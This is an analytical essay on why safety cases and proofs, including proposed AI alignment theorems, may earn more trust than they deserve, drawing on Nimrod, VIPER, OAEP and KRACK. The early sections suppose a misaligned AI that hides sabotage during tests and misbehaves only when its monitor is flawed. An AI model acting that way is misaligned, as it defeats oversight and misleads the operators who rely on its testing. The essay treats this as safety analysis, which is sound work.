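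Littlewood and Rushby allow a system to be perfect with respect to one type of failure, so a developer might make the narrower claim that a model never deliberately sabotages its operator's work, even if it makes honest mistakes. This could be true of a real model. But the developer would need a definition of deliberate sabotage precise enough to support a proof, as well as evidence beyond good behaviour in tests, since a misaligned model might behave well in tests too. At present it is hard to see what could justify assigning the claim a high probability.

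It seems more promising to treat the network as the complex main system and put a small verified program in front of it, which might block any command outside a fixed list. This is close to Carey's suggestion of a small, verified shutdown module. Such a program would help where simple code can recognise the harm, such as a drug dose above a set limit, but it would do little about a subtly misleading research report.

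Even then, multiplying the two probabilities might not be valid. The third step of Littlewood and Rushby's argument requires that a failure of the main system give no information about whether the backup is imperfect. This is reasonable for reactor software, which doesn't search for weaknesses in its backup. A capable misaligned AI might, and it might behave well unless it found one. Suppose one monitor in a thousand has a flaw, and the AI misbehaves only when its own monitor is flawed. Both then fail in the same one case in a thousand, whereas multiplying the probabilities would give one in a million. A reviewer who took this possibility seriously could still count the monitor's probability of perfection, but could not multiply the chance of a flaw by the AI's rate of misbehaviour.

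### Adding a second argument

Since any argument might be flawed, it could seem hopeless to try to show that a risk is extremely small. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt left by the first. Their example is a 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. The analysis had three parts:

- According to several physical theories, any such black hole would evaporate almost at once.
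- If it didn't evaporate, it could be dangerous only if it was able to shed electric charge quickly, and current physics suggests that it could not.
- If it could do that too, then any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe.

Each part of the argument in the collider's safety report matters only if the parts before it have failed. Ord and colleagues thought this made the argument much stronger, but they still wanted further work before anyone treated the report as conclusive.

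In the chemical plant example, suppose the developer finds a second argument, based on the plant's design, for the same one-in-a-million bound. Like the first, it has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 per cent, and the chance of an accident falls from 0.5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

Now suppose that both arguments rely on the same list of dangerous valve settings, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that the list is incomplete. Each argument is still 10 per cent likely to be unsound overall, but the chance that both are unsound is now about 5.3 per cent, and the chance of an accident is about 0.26 per cent. The second argument roughly halves the risk, rather than cutting it tenfold as it first appeared to. An alignment theorem and a set of behavioural tests for an AI system might share a weakness of this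 kind if the same people judged the model's answers in both training and testing.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, work through a similar case, in which an assessor wants to establish that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95 per cent confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90 per cent. If the two methods are independent, the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent multiply to 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. If the assessor is only 90 per cent sure that the methods are diverse and independent enough, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5 per cent by 90 per cent and get about 89.5 per cent.

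That last figure seems too low, since testing by itself provided 95 per cent. The calculation gives neither method any credit if they turn out not to be independent. Elsewhere in the report, Bloomfield and Rushby note that two overlapping pieces of evidence are together worth at least as much as the stronger one. If the assessor uses 95 per cent for the one case in ten where independence fails, the overall figure is about 99 per cent.

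### How far to trust the numbers

The probabilities of 0.9 and 5 per cent in the chemical plant example are invented. In a real safety case somebody would have to supply them, and there are good reasons to be sceptical of the results.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods of calculating confidence in safety cases and similar arguments. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the output still made sense. They found implausible results for nine methods and had no suitable worked example for the other three.

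One of the methods calculated confidence that a system was safe based partly on confidence that its engineers had identified all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the hazard identification from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent. By this method, someone with almost no confidence in the hazard analysis would still be fairly sure that the system was safe.

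In another example, an engineer's choice about how to count hazards affected the rating of a safety claim far more than a failed verification did. The argument covered 21 hazards, and the evidence for 20 of them was a formal verification result. With good evidence throughout, the method rated support for the claim at 0.80 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway changed the verification result for one hazard from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable, the rating fell only to 0.77. When they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it, the rating dropped to 0.08.

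The formula from Ord and colleagues passes the first of these tests. If the probability that the plant theorem's assumptions hold falls from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, the chance of an accident rises from about 0.005 to 5 per cent, as it should. But Graydon and Holloway also object that nobody has trustworthy data to put into such calculations, and that people may trust precise-looking output more than they should. Both objections apply to the formula. Ord and colleagues concede that, for the collider, there is very little basis for choosing P(X|not A).

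*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett and five colleagues, is the main attempt to calculate confidence for a frontier AI case. It applies Assurance 2.0, a full method developed from the 2020 manifesto, to a hypothetical argument that a model would not enable serious cyberattacks. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence by considering logical soundness, probability, deliberate challenge and the risks that remain. Barrett and colleagues focused on one small part of the argument, the claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depended on seven elements, including how quickly staff would detect the attack and whether tests of the emergency procedure were realistic.

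The team gave the elements illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, which multiplied to an overall confidence of about 0.17. A more cautious calculation, which adds up the doubts and doesn't require the elements to be independent, gave zero. For this one fragment to reach 95 per cent, each element would need to be about 99.3 per cent certain, which the team thought would be extremely difficult given how poorly people understand frontier AI. A full safety case would have many more elements. Under both calculations, a more thorough case gets a lower confidence, since every extra claim adds some doubt.

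The team concluded that the numbers were useful for comparing versions of an argument and finding its weak points, but not as absolute measures of confidence. Safety practitioners seem even more doubtful. In an interview study the paper cites, 13 of 19 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

The paper also describes using language models as a panel of experts to estimate some of the probabilities, partly so that others could reproduce the estimates. Reproducibility is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

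In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either of these calculations for general use, though they think them appropriate for some arguments. Their new method depends on how claims are related. For example, confidence can rise when several pieces of evidence support the same claim, while the method takes a weighted average when the claims concern separate hazards. They argue that it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. If they are right, that removes an important objection. But Graydon and Holloway had also asked for evidence that different reviewers would arrive at similar figures and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents, and avoiding the counterexamples would not provide it.

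A proof needs all of its assumptions to hold, so if they are independent, the probability that they all hold is the product of their individual probabilities. A low product means that the theorem may well not apply to the system, but it doesn't mean that the system is probably unsafe.

Avoiding numbers also has dangers, and Bloomfield and Rushby give two examples. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, managers relied on numerical estimates of the risk that were far too low, while engineers had serious concerns that they had not expressed as numbers.

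A reasonable compromise is to try a wide range of inputs and see which conclusions hold for all of them. In the chemical plant example, suppose the probability that the assumptions hold could be from 0.5 to 0.99, and the chance of an accident if they don't could be from 1 to 20 per cent. The overall chance of an accident then ranges from about 0.01 per cent to 10 per cent. This range is thousandfold, so nobody should quote a single figure from it as a measurement. But even the lowest value is about 100 times the theorem's bound of one in a million, and anywhere in the range the developer would gain far more from checking the assumptions than from proving a tighter bound.

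## Why do safety cases and mathematics earn more trust than they should?

A developer who wants to make a system safer has good reason to check a theorem's assumptions before trying to prove a tighter bound. But developers also write safety cases to get systems approved, and an impressive document may serve that purpose as well as an informative one. Safety engineers have complained for years about safety cases that impress more than they inform, though mostly about ones without theorems. Fewer studies have examined whether mathematics earns undue trust, but in one experiment some readers rated research more highly when it included a meaningless equation.

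### Safety work that cannot reveal danger

Safety activities sometimes reassure people without good reason. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call this "probative blindness" and find it both in accidents examined with hindsight and in everyday safety work. Evidence is probative if it helps to prove something, so a safety test is probative if its result would probably have been different had the system been dangerous.

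Suppose an engineer thinks a medical pump is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and the pump then passes an audit that 98 per cent of safe pumps would pass. If 95 per cent of dangerous pumps would pass too, the engineer's confidence should rise to:

(0.8 × 0.98) / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.805

The audit has added half a percentage point to the engineer's confidence. If only 20 per cent of dangerous pumps would pass, that confidence should instead rise to about 95 per cent. The certificate might look the same in both cases, so someone who reads only the certificate can't tell how much confidence it should add.

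Checking a proof has the same weakness when the doubt is about the assumptions. A proof checker would accept the toy theorem about honesty whether or not human judges could spot false answers, so passing the check is no evidence about whether they can.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire on a routine mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) gives the technical cause as leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

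BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the wider causes of the loss. The work took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and produced a large amount of paperwork concluding that the aircraft was safe. It ended in March 2005, about 18 months before the fire.

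In passages that appear in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Haddon-Cave wrote that the Nimrod safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Many people believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and he thought this belief had fatally undermined the work. A long record is evidence about an aircraft, but it becomes less relevant as the aircraft ages, and he listed the neglect of ageing among the faults of the military's safety cases.

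The belief also affected what the team did. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the review called the safety case an "archaeological" exercise. The team dug up design data and old documents to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe, rather than carrying out new analysis and looking for gaps. The review also criticised the ministry and QinetiQ for failing to ask intelligent questions.

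Haddon-Cave (2017) later told a nuclear industry audience that the military regime had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The shortcomings he listed included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and "shelf-ware", meaning documents that sit unused once filed. Auditors tended to look at how a safety case had been produced and not at the product (Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*), so a dangerous aircraft could pass an audit almost as easily as a safe one.

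This looks like a clear instance of probative blindness, though an avoidable one. Haddon-Cave concluded that XV230 would not have been lost if the team had prepared the safety case with proper skill, care and attention. The Nimrod case is therefore evidence of what can happen when people assume their conclusion from the start, but it provides no direct evidence about theorems.

### Does arguing for safety bias the people who do it?

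Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the fault lies in the task itself. Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People look for evidence that supports the goal they have set themselves, and interpret what they find in its favour. Psychologists call this confirmation bias.
2. If the goal is to show that a system is safe, engineers will concentrate on the evidence that it is.
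3. Such evidence can always be found, and someone can always build an argument from it, whether or not the system is safe.
4. So regulators should not certify systems on the basis of arguments for their safety.

She prefers methods that start from the ways a system could cause harm. In one of her examples, analysts looked for ways a new American missile defence system might launch by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as its designers intended.

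In a 2014 discussion on a system safety mailing list, Leveson added that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, since the developer doesn't choose what to tell the regulator. That seems too strong, because an engineer who follows a prescribed method for finding hazards still has to decide which ones are credible, and may prefer a short list.

Other engineers on the list doubted that safety cases were the problem. Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias mattered so much, it did not badly affect the engineers who check compliance for civil aircraft, where regulators don't rely on safety cases. In a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one participant saw no systematic difference between assessors in the two systems, and knew of companies that submitted the same arguments about the same equipment to both. These are informed impressions, but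 people are poor at noticing this kind of bias in colleagues they respect. At the other extreme, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) holds that researchers have shown that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who are among the leading researchers on safety cases, take a middle position in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* They reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers always write the case after development is over, but accept that the worry about confirmation bias is credible. They also say there is poor evidence that safety cases are worth their cost, though most other safety activities have the same problem.

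Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, agrees with Leveson that safety cases can suffer from confirmation bias, come too late to influence the design, or turn into paperwork. However, he blames poor practice, not the idea of a safety case. He thinks engineers should treat each claim as a proposal and look for reasons it might be false before building on it.

Both sides cite the Nimrod accident. According to Leveson's slides, the investigation placed primary responsibility for it on the use of safety cases. But Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss, so Hawkins's reading seems closer to what the review found. Haddon-Cave did, however, recommend renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". He evidently thought that how people describe the task affects how they carry it out, which is a large part of Leveson's point.

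The same worry applies to AI developers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats blind spots as inevitable when developers assess their own systems. A developer who expects a model to be honest might read an honesty theorem as confirming this, and not ask which of the theorem's assumptions the training run met.

### Counting fallacies in real safety cases

Biased or careless reasoning should be visible in the arguments themselves. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for it in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two team members read each argument separately, marked any faulty reasoning, and then met to agree on a final list.

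| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically in European airspace | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Opalinus Clay, Switzerland | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing the whole of European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 14 |

A fallacy that both reviewers spotted appears only once in the final lists. For the waste store, the reviewers later decided that one of the three suspected fallacies was valid reasoning.

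More than half of the 29 fallacies in the first case involved evidence that didn't support the claim it was attached to. For instance, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crew training design was valid. The case offered four statements in support, but only one was relevant. The other three established that various parts of the training had been specified, which doesn't show whether the training would work. A theorem in a safety case can likewise be true but irrelevant to the claim it is meant to support.

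The third case argued that European airspace would be safe if each region followed the rules. Both reviewers objected that it ignored what might happen between regions, such as when one controller hands an aircraft to another.

Greenwell and colleagues used this survey and five existing catalogues to compile a list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers to watch for. One, which they call oversimplification, is citing evidence from a model without showing that the model corresponds to the real system. This is the central mistake in giving an alignment theorem too much credit. They left out fallacies of formal deduction, reasoning that engineers can write a purely deductive argument in formal language and have a computer check it. Their list therefore covers the kinds of mistake that checking a proof would not catch.

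We should be cautious about the counts, because two of the three cases were preliminary and a fallacy in the argument doesn't mean that the system is unsafe. The reviewers also disagreed a great deal: only eight of the 45 fallacies on the final lists had been marked by both. Part of the gap arose because reviewer A stopped marking one recurring mistake, but the two also disagreed about which passages were ambiguous. So we can't infer from the study how common fallacies are in safety cases generally. It does suggest that a single careful reader, even one who knows what to look for, will miss many of them.

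### An experiment with a meaningless equation

The mathematician Kimmo Eriksson moved into social science in mid-career and thought some of his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics. They sometimes mistook properties of a model for properties of the real world, or seemed to add mathematics to make a paper look more impressive. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether adding mathematics has that effect.

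Eriksson recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Each read the abstracts of two well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among people in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. For each participant, one of the abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence that presented an equation as a mathematical model developed to describe "sequential effects". Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

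On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the other one. The difference depended on what they had studied:

| Area of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the added equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

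The overall effect is modest. The equation shifted the average by less than a quarter of the standard deviation of individual differences in rating, which was 21 points. The result for people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology is consistent with no effect. With only 16 participants from medicine, the experiment provides very little evidence about them. Experience reading research did not appear to protect people, since the effect was at least as strong among participants who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

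Eriksson said that he had not tested the cause. Training in mathematics might protect people from the effect, or the groups might differ in some other way. He cites a related experiment by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in which non-experts found explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, but neuroscience experts did not. People may be impressed by whatever they don't understand, and mathematics may be just one example.

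The experiment differed greatly from a regulator's review. The participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, and nothing depended on their answers. A professional assessor would have more time and could question the developer. Many assessors also have technical degrees, which would put them in the group that showed no effect. But Eriksson's equation was nonsense, and anyone who tried to connect it to the abstract would have noticed. An alignment theorem would be valid and on the right topic, so a reader who could follow every line of the proof might still not notice that it describes a different system from the one awaiting approval.

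### Mathiness

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer coined the word "mathiness" for writing that mixes words and symbols without connecting them tightly. His example of good practice was Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth, in which "capital" referred to a variable in the equations, to figures in the national accounts, and to actual machines and buildings. Romer argued that a later model had an input called "location" but that its mathematics gave the label no clear meaning. Readers could then accept a statement about the symbol and form a belief about actual places.

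Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt borrowed the term in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) for mathematics that impresses or confuses readers instead of making things clearer. One form is a theorem that lends authority to a paper without supporting its main claim. They gave the example of the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. The paper included a theorem that the method converges on convex problems, which have a single valley to descend into. Training a neural network is generally not a convex problem, so the theorem did not cover the method's main use. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong as well. Steinhardt also criticised some mathematics in one of his own papers, which he thought might have made the work seem deeper than it was.

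Researchers kept using Adam because it worked well in practice, so the theorem had little influence on their choice and probably did little harm. An alignment theorem might do more harm. If a model could behave well in tests and badly later, success in practice is weaker evidence of safety, and the argument has to rely more on the theorem.

Romer's concern with labels applies especially to alignment. A theorem may define "honest" as giving the answer that an idealised judge would reward. Someone who reads "the system is honest" in a summary will probably understand the word in its everyday sense, but the proof does not show that the system is honest in that sense.

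### Who gives a theorem too much credit?

These findings suggest how a theorem could gain credibility by the time it informs a decision. The explanation involves four groups of people, and the evidence for it weakens from the first group to the last.

Researchers want others to use their results, so they may describe a theorem as more general than its formal statement. For example, the abstracts of some papers on the off-switch game leave out conditions that the theorems need, and Lipton and Steinhardt found similar problems elsewhere in machine learning. It is unclear how common this is, and an author may reasonably expect specialists to supply the missing conditions.

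Developers want their systems approved. The Nimrod review and Leveson's argument both suggest that people who expect a system to be safe will look for material that supports that view, and a theorem with a reassuring title would suit this purpose well. Something similar may have happened with VIPER, a microprocessor advertised as proven correct. A firm that marketed it later began legal action over that description. Applying this to frontier AI is an inference from other industries.

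Reviewers may lack the mathematics to judge the theorem, or may understand the mathematics but know too little about the AI system. Eriksson's experiment offers some indirect support for the first possibility. For the second, Hawkins distinguishes a rebuttal, which is evidence that a claim is false, from an undercutting challenge, which shows only that the argument fails to support the claim. An untested assumption undercuts a safety claim without rebutting it, so a reviewer who looked only for signs of dishonest behaviour could find nothing wrong. Reviewers may also doubt the wrong thing, like the non-specialists Rushby described who worried most about bugs in the theorem prover.

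Officials may see only a summary, though this step in the argument is almost entirely conjecture. An official who reads that a system is "provably honest" won't know to ask about human judges unless someone mentions them. But officials can ask for advice, and some will distrust such a phrase.

None of these people has to be dishonest or foolish. The researcher may expect users to check the proof's assumptions, and the developer may think the journal's referees already did. The reviewer may check the proof, find it correct and say so. An official could then reasonably rely on the reviewer, although nobody has checked whether the assumptions hold for this system.

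In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, most safety practitioners doubted quantitative methods. If practitioners are as doubtful about theorems, the account could also be wrong about the direction of the error, and they may give a good theorem too little credit rather than too much.

No known study has tested how regulators respond to alignment theorems, but an experiment like Eriksson's would be fairly easy to run. Assessors could read two safety cases of similar quality, only one of which included a valid theorem. The theorem's key assumption would already have failed a test reported elsewhere in the file, so any confidence the theorem added would be unearned. If the effect were as large as Eriksson's, an experiment with about 160 assessors would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Other assessors could read a version with strong evidence for the assumption, which should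 raise their confidence. If ratings rose by the same amount in both versions, assessors would be responding to the presence of a theorem rather than to evidence that it applied.

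## What happened when proofs vouched for chips, cryptography and software?

People have cited proofs in support of real products since at least the 1980s. The mathematics has mostly been correct. Problems have usually come from parts of the product that the proof did not cover, and from descriptions that did not mention those parts.

### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1980s, John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott of the UK Ministry of Defence's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) designed VIPER, a processor for systems that could kill people if they failed, such as aircraft controls. They kept it very simple so that they could prove its design correct. It halted when it detected an error, whereas an ordinary processor might carry on with a wrong result.

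A direct proof that the circuit did what a programmer would expect was out of reach. The team instead described VIPER at four levels:

- The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and on the registers, the processor's small internal stores.
- The major-state machine divides an instruction into phases, such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic.
- The block model shows the main components, including the arithmetic unit, and how they connect.
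- The gate level describes the circuit in enough detail to manufacture it.

If each level correctly implemented the one above, the gates would implement the top level. NASA commissioned a review of how much of this chain existed, and Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found large gaps:

| Link | Work done | Outcome |
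|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | A proof by hand, then a machine-checked proof | Proved, after corrections to the major-state description |
| Major-state machine to block model | None completed | Dropped in favour of a direct link from the top level |
| Top level to block model | A formal derivation of what the block model does for each instruction | Never proved to match the top level |
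| Block model to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns | No proof that the patterns covered every case |

Avra Cohn of Cambridge University did the machine-checked work. Her proof of the first link took six months and more than a million inference steps, and it exposed errors that Cullyer's hand proof had missed. One error was that the major-state machine checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the instruction it had just fetched. The chips did not have this error, because the team had written the major-state description only for the proof.

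The one complete proof was therefore not connected to any lower level of the design. It also covered less than its name suggests. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* explains that both descriptions contained the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not have to establish that VIPER added correctly.

Unlike ordinary testing, the simulation could cover several cases with one test. An AND gate outputs 0 if either input is 0, so a test with one input at 0 and the other marked "unknown" covers two cases. With well-chosen patterns, engineers can cover every case without running each one. RSRE found design errors this way that it thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But the arithmetic unit was too large for the method, so RSRE tested it in eight slices and relied on conventional engineering arguments for the whole.

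Even a complete chain would have left out some of VIPER's safety features. The top level did not cover resets, or the halt when memory fails to respond. It also did not define the add instruction's result as the sum of two signed numbers, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a program added correctly.

### From research report to brochure

Kershaw (1987) wrote in *The VIPER Microprocessor* that formal techniques had shown that the design implied the top-level specification. He added that "proof" has no mathematical meaning for a physical object, which may wear out. Another paper by the team claimed a proof down to the gates but said that part of the chain was still unfinished.

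VIPER's marketing and press coverage left out these reservations. In December 1987 Charter Technologies, a small English firm that sold tools for VIPER, published a brochure offering "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". The technical press reported that VIPER had been shown mathematically to be free of design faults.

Cohn had not finished her work on the block model at that point, and she never did. She ran short of resources, and nobody had developed the theory of bit strings that the proof needed. The manufacturers had begun making chips before she started work on the first link, so her proofs could hardly have influenced them.

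Cohn warned in 1989 that the word "verified" must not "be allowed to confer a false sense of security". Nobody can prove that a specification captures what its designers intended, or that a physical chip matches its description. She had seen how easily a description can fail to match the chip. When she turned the block diagram into logic, she swapped the names of two lines, got plausible results, and noticed the mistake only later, during an unsystematic inspection. She wanted anyone who called a device verified to state the level of description and the working assumptions. She guessed, while saying this was not an expert opinion, that proofs about abstract designs contributed fairly little to the reliability of real systems.

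Brock and Hunt reached a similar view of VIPER. They considered it verified in the traditional engineering sense, through extensive simulation and informal checks, but not formally verified. Their company had some stake in the conclusion because it was developing its own verified processor, but the VIPER team largely accepted the findings. Kershaw wrote a foreword acknowledging that the proof was incomplete, and Cullyer wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft, according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines*.

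### A lawsuit about the word "proof"

VIPER sold badly. Many customers found it too slow and simple, or preferred processors they already knew, and the ministry could not require its contractors to use it. One defence project used it, as did a system controlling signals at Australian railway crossings. In January 1991 Charter took the ministry to the High Court, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this, but Charter went into liquidation before the case was heard, so no court ruled on it.

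By then nobody had found a bug in the chips. The dispute was over whether the evidence for VIPER amounted to a proof, which depended partly on what "proof" meant. Brock and Hunt wanted complete formal specifications at every level and proofs connecting them. Some of their colleagues defined a formal proof as a sequence of formulas, each an axiom or the result of applying a fixed mechanical rule to earlier ones. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software firm Praxis, objected that most of mathematics would fail this test. Mathematicians usually accept a theorem because other mathematicians have read, discussed and used the argument, and he thought that standard was good enough for engineers.

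Thomas was right about mathematics, but the brochure's claim about VIPER was too strong by his definition as well. Cullyer's hand proof was about a faulty description. Cohn, an expert who had spent years on the problem, was not persuaded. When she inspected the block model's results for addition, subtraction and comparison, she could not tell whether they were right.

MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that a court would one day have to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. The ministry remained enthusiastic, and in April 1991 it issued an interim standard that pointed towards fully formal proof for its most critical software.

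### "Provable security" in cryptography

Cryptographers usually prove a scheme secure by reduction. They show that anyone able to break the scheme could also solve a problem thought to be intractable, such as factoring very large numbers. The theorem depends on that problem being hard, on a definition of what counts as a break, and on a description of the scheme.

Koblitz and Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) that security proofs in cryptography often confuse and mislead people. They developed the criticism over 15 years and summarised it in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019). In their view, non-specialists assume a "proof" is completely certain and too technical for them to question. Koblitz and Menezes prefer to call it an "argument", which people expect to read and might dispute.

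Their Bluetooth example shows how a small simplification can matter. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other the x- and y-coordinates of a point on a curve. Each device then computes a shared key from the point it receives and a secret number it has chosen. Both display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the two match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this pairing method was secure.

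Nine years later, Biham and Neumann broke it. An attacker between the devices could replace each y-coordinate with zero and leave the x-coordinates alone. The real devices calculated the six-digit number from the x-coordinates only, so the displays still matched. A quarter of the time, both secret numbers were even and both devices ended up with a key of zero, which the attacker knew. Lindell had treated each point in the proof as a single abstract object and calculated the six-digit number from the whole point. Had the real devices done the same, the owner would almost certainly have seen two different numbers.

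Some proofs were wrong. Koblitz and Menezes list ten flawed proofs for schemes of practical importance, seven of them from cryptography's two most prestigious conferences. Going by publication dates, the flaws took two to eleven years to be discovered, and six of them took at least seven years. Koblitz and Menezes blame pressure to publish, short deadlines, and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers need not read.

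Other cryptographers replied sharply. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich called the 2004 claims "utterly wrong". He argued that intuition is a worse guide in cryptography than elsewhere because attackers do what designers did not expect, so rigorous analysis is indispensable. He also argued that assumptions differ in quality, that replacing a complicated assumption with a simple one people can evaluate is real progress, and that mistakes in proofs are a reason to take more care over them. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, a blog post about a later article by Koblitz, said it was hard to see how lacking a proof could make a statement more likely to be correct.

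This is a good defence of proofs, but it doesn't answer the complaint about how people understand them. Still, the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes say it would be wrong to reject proofs in cryptography, because they impose discipline and rule out whole classes of attack, which lets testers concentrate on the rest. Goldreich wants the assumptions and goals stated clearly.

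Clear statements aren't always enough, though. *breaking provably secure systems* (2010) gives a theorist's account of a colleague who was trying to prove an operating system secure. The colleague believed that a certain formula meant the system had no leaks. The theorist showed him that the formula was true of every function, so proving it would have revealed nothing about the system. The colleague was unperturbed and said they would have to find another formula.

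### The gap in the OAEP proof

OAEP is a method of mixing a message with random data before encrypting it. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced it in 1994 with a proof, and the version for RSA, the best-known public-key cipher, became the industry standard. Many people believed it was provably secure even against an attacker who intercepts an encrypted message and can have any other message decrypted, both before and after the interception.

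The proof was meant to show that these decryptions would not help, because the attacker could work out the answers from calculations already made. In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Shoup noticed that the argument also used random values generated while encrypting the intercepted message, which the attacker does not have. The proof was valid only against a weaker attacker, who has to stop asking for decryptions after intercepting the message. Shoup also proved that no standard argument could close the gap for OAEP in general.

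Shoup stressed that he had not found an attack on the RSA version. That version turned out to be secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design", because of special algebraic properties of RSA. He sketched a proof for one setting of RSA, and *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* extended it to all settings. The new proof needs a stronger assumption than the original, that an attacker can't recover even one particular part of the cipher's input. For RSA, this is equivalent to the usual assumption that an attacker can't recover the whole input.

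The theorem held again after the repair, but it offered less assurance than before. Shoup pointed out that the reduction is inefficient, so it gives a less meaningful guarantee for keys of ordinary length. Both proofs also treat a hash function, which scrambles data in a fixed way, as if it were perfectly random. In the same year, James Manger found an attack that used timing and error messages, which the definition of security did not cover. The time a device took to reject a faulty message, or the wording of its error, could reveal information about the secret.

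Programmers did at least hear about the flaw. A comment in the source code of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, directs readers to Shoup's paper and the new proof. The comment appears in a copy of the code hosted by the standards body ETSI.

### KRACK and the Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, which described the attack known as KRACK. It worked as follows:

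1. The phone installs the key when the third message arrives, and starts counting the packets it encrypts.
2. The attacker blocks the phone's reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and restarts its count.
4. The encryption is safe only if the phone never repeats a count with the same key. Once it does, the attacker can decrypt some of the traffic.

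The attacker never learns the key and never impersonates either side in the handshake, so the theorem is still true. The proof did not model key installation, so it could not rule out installing the same key twice. Manufacturers fixed the problem with software updates.

### Verified software under test

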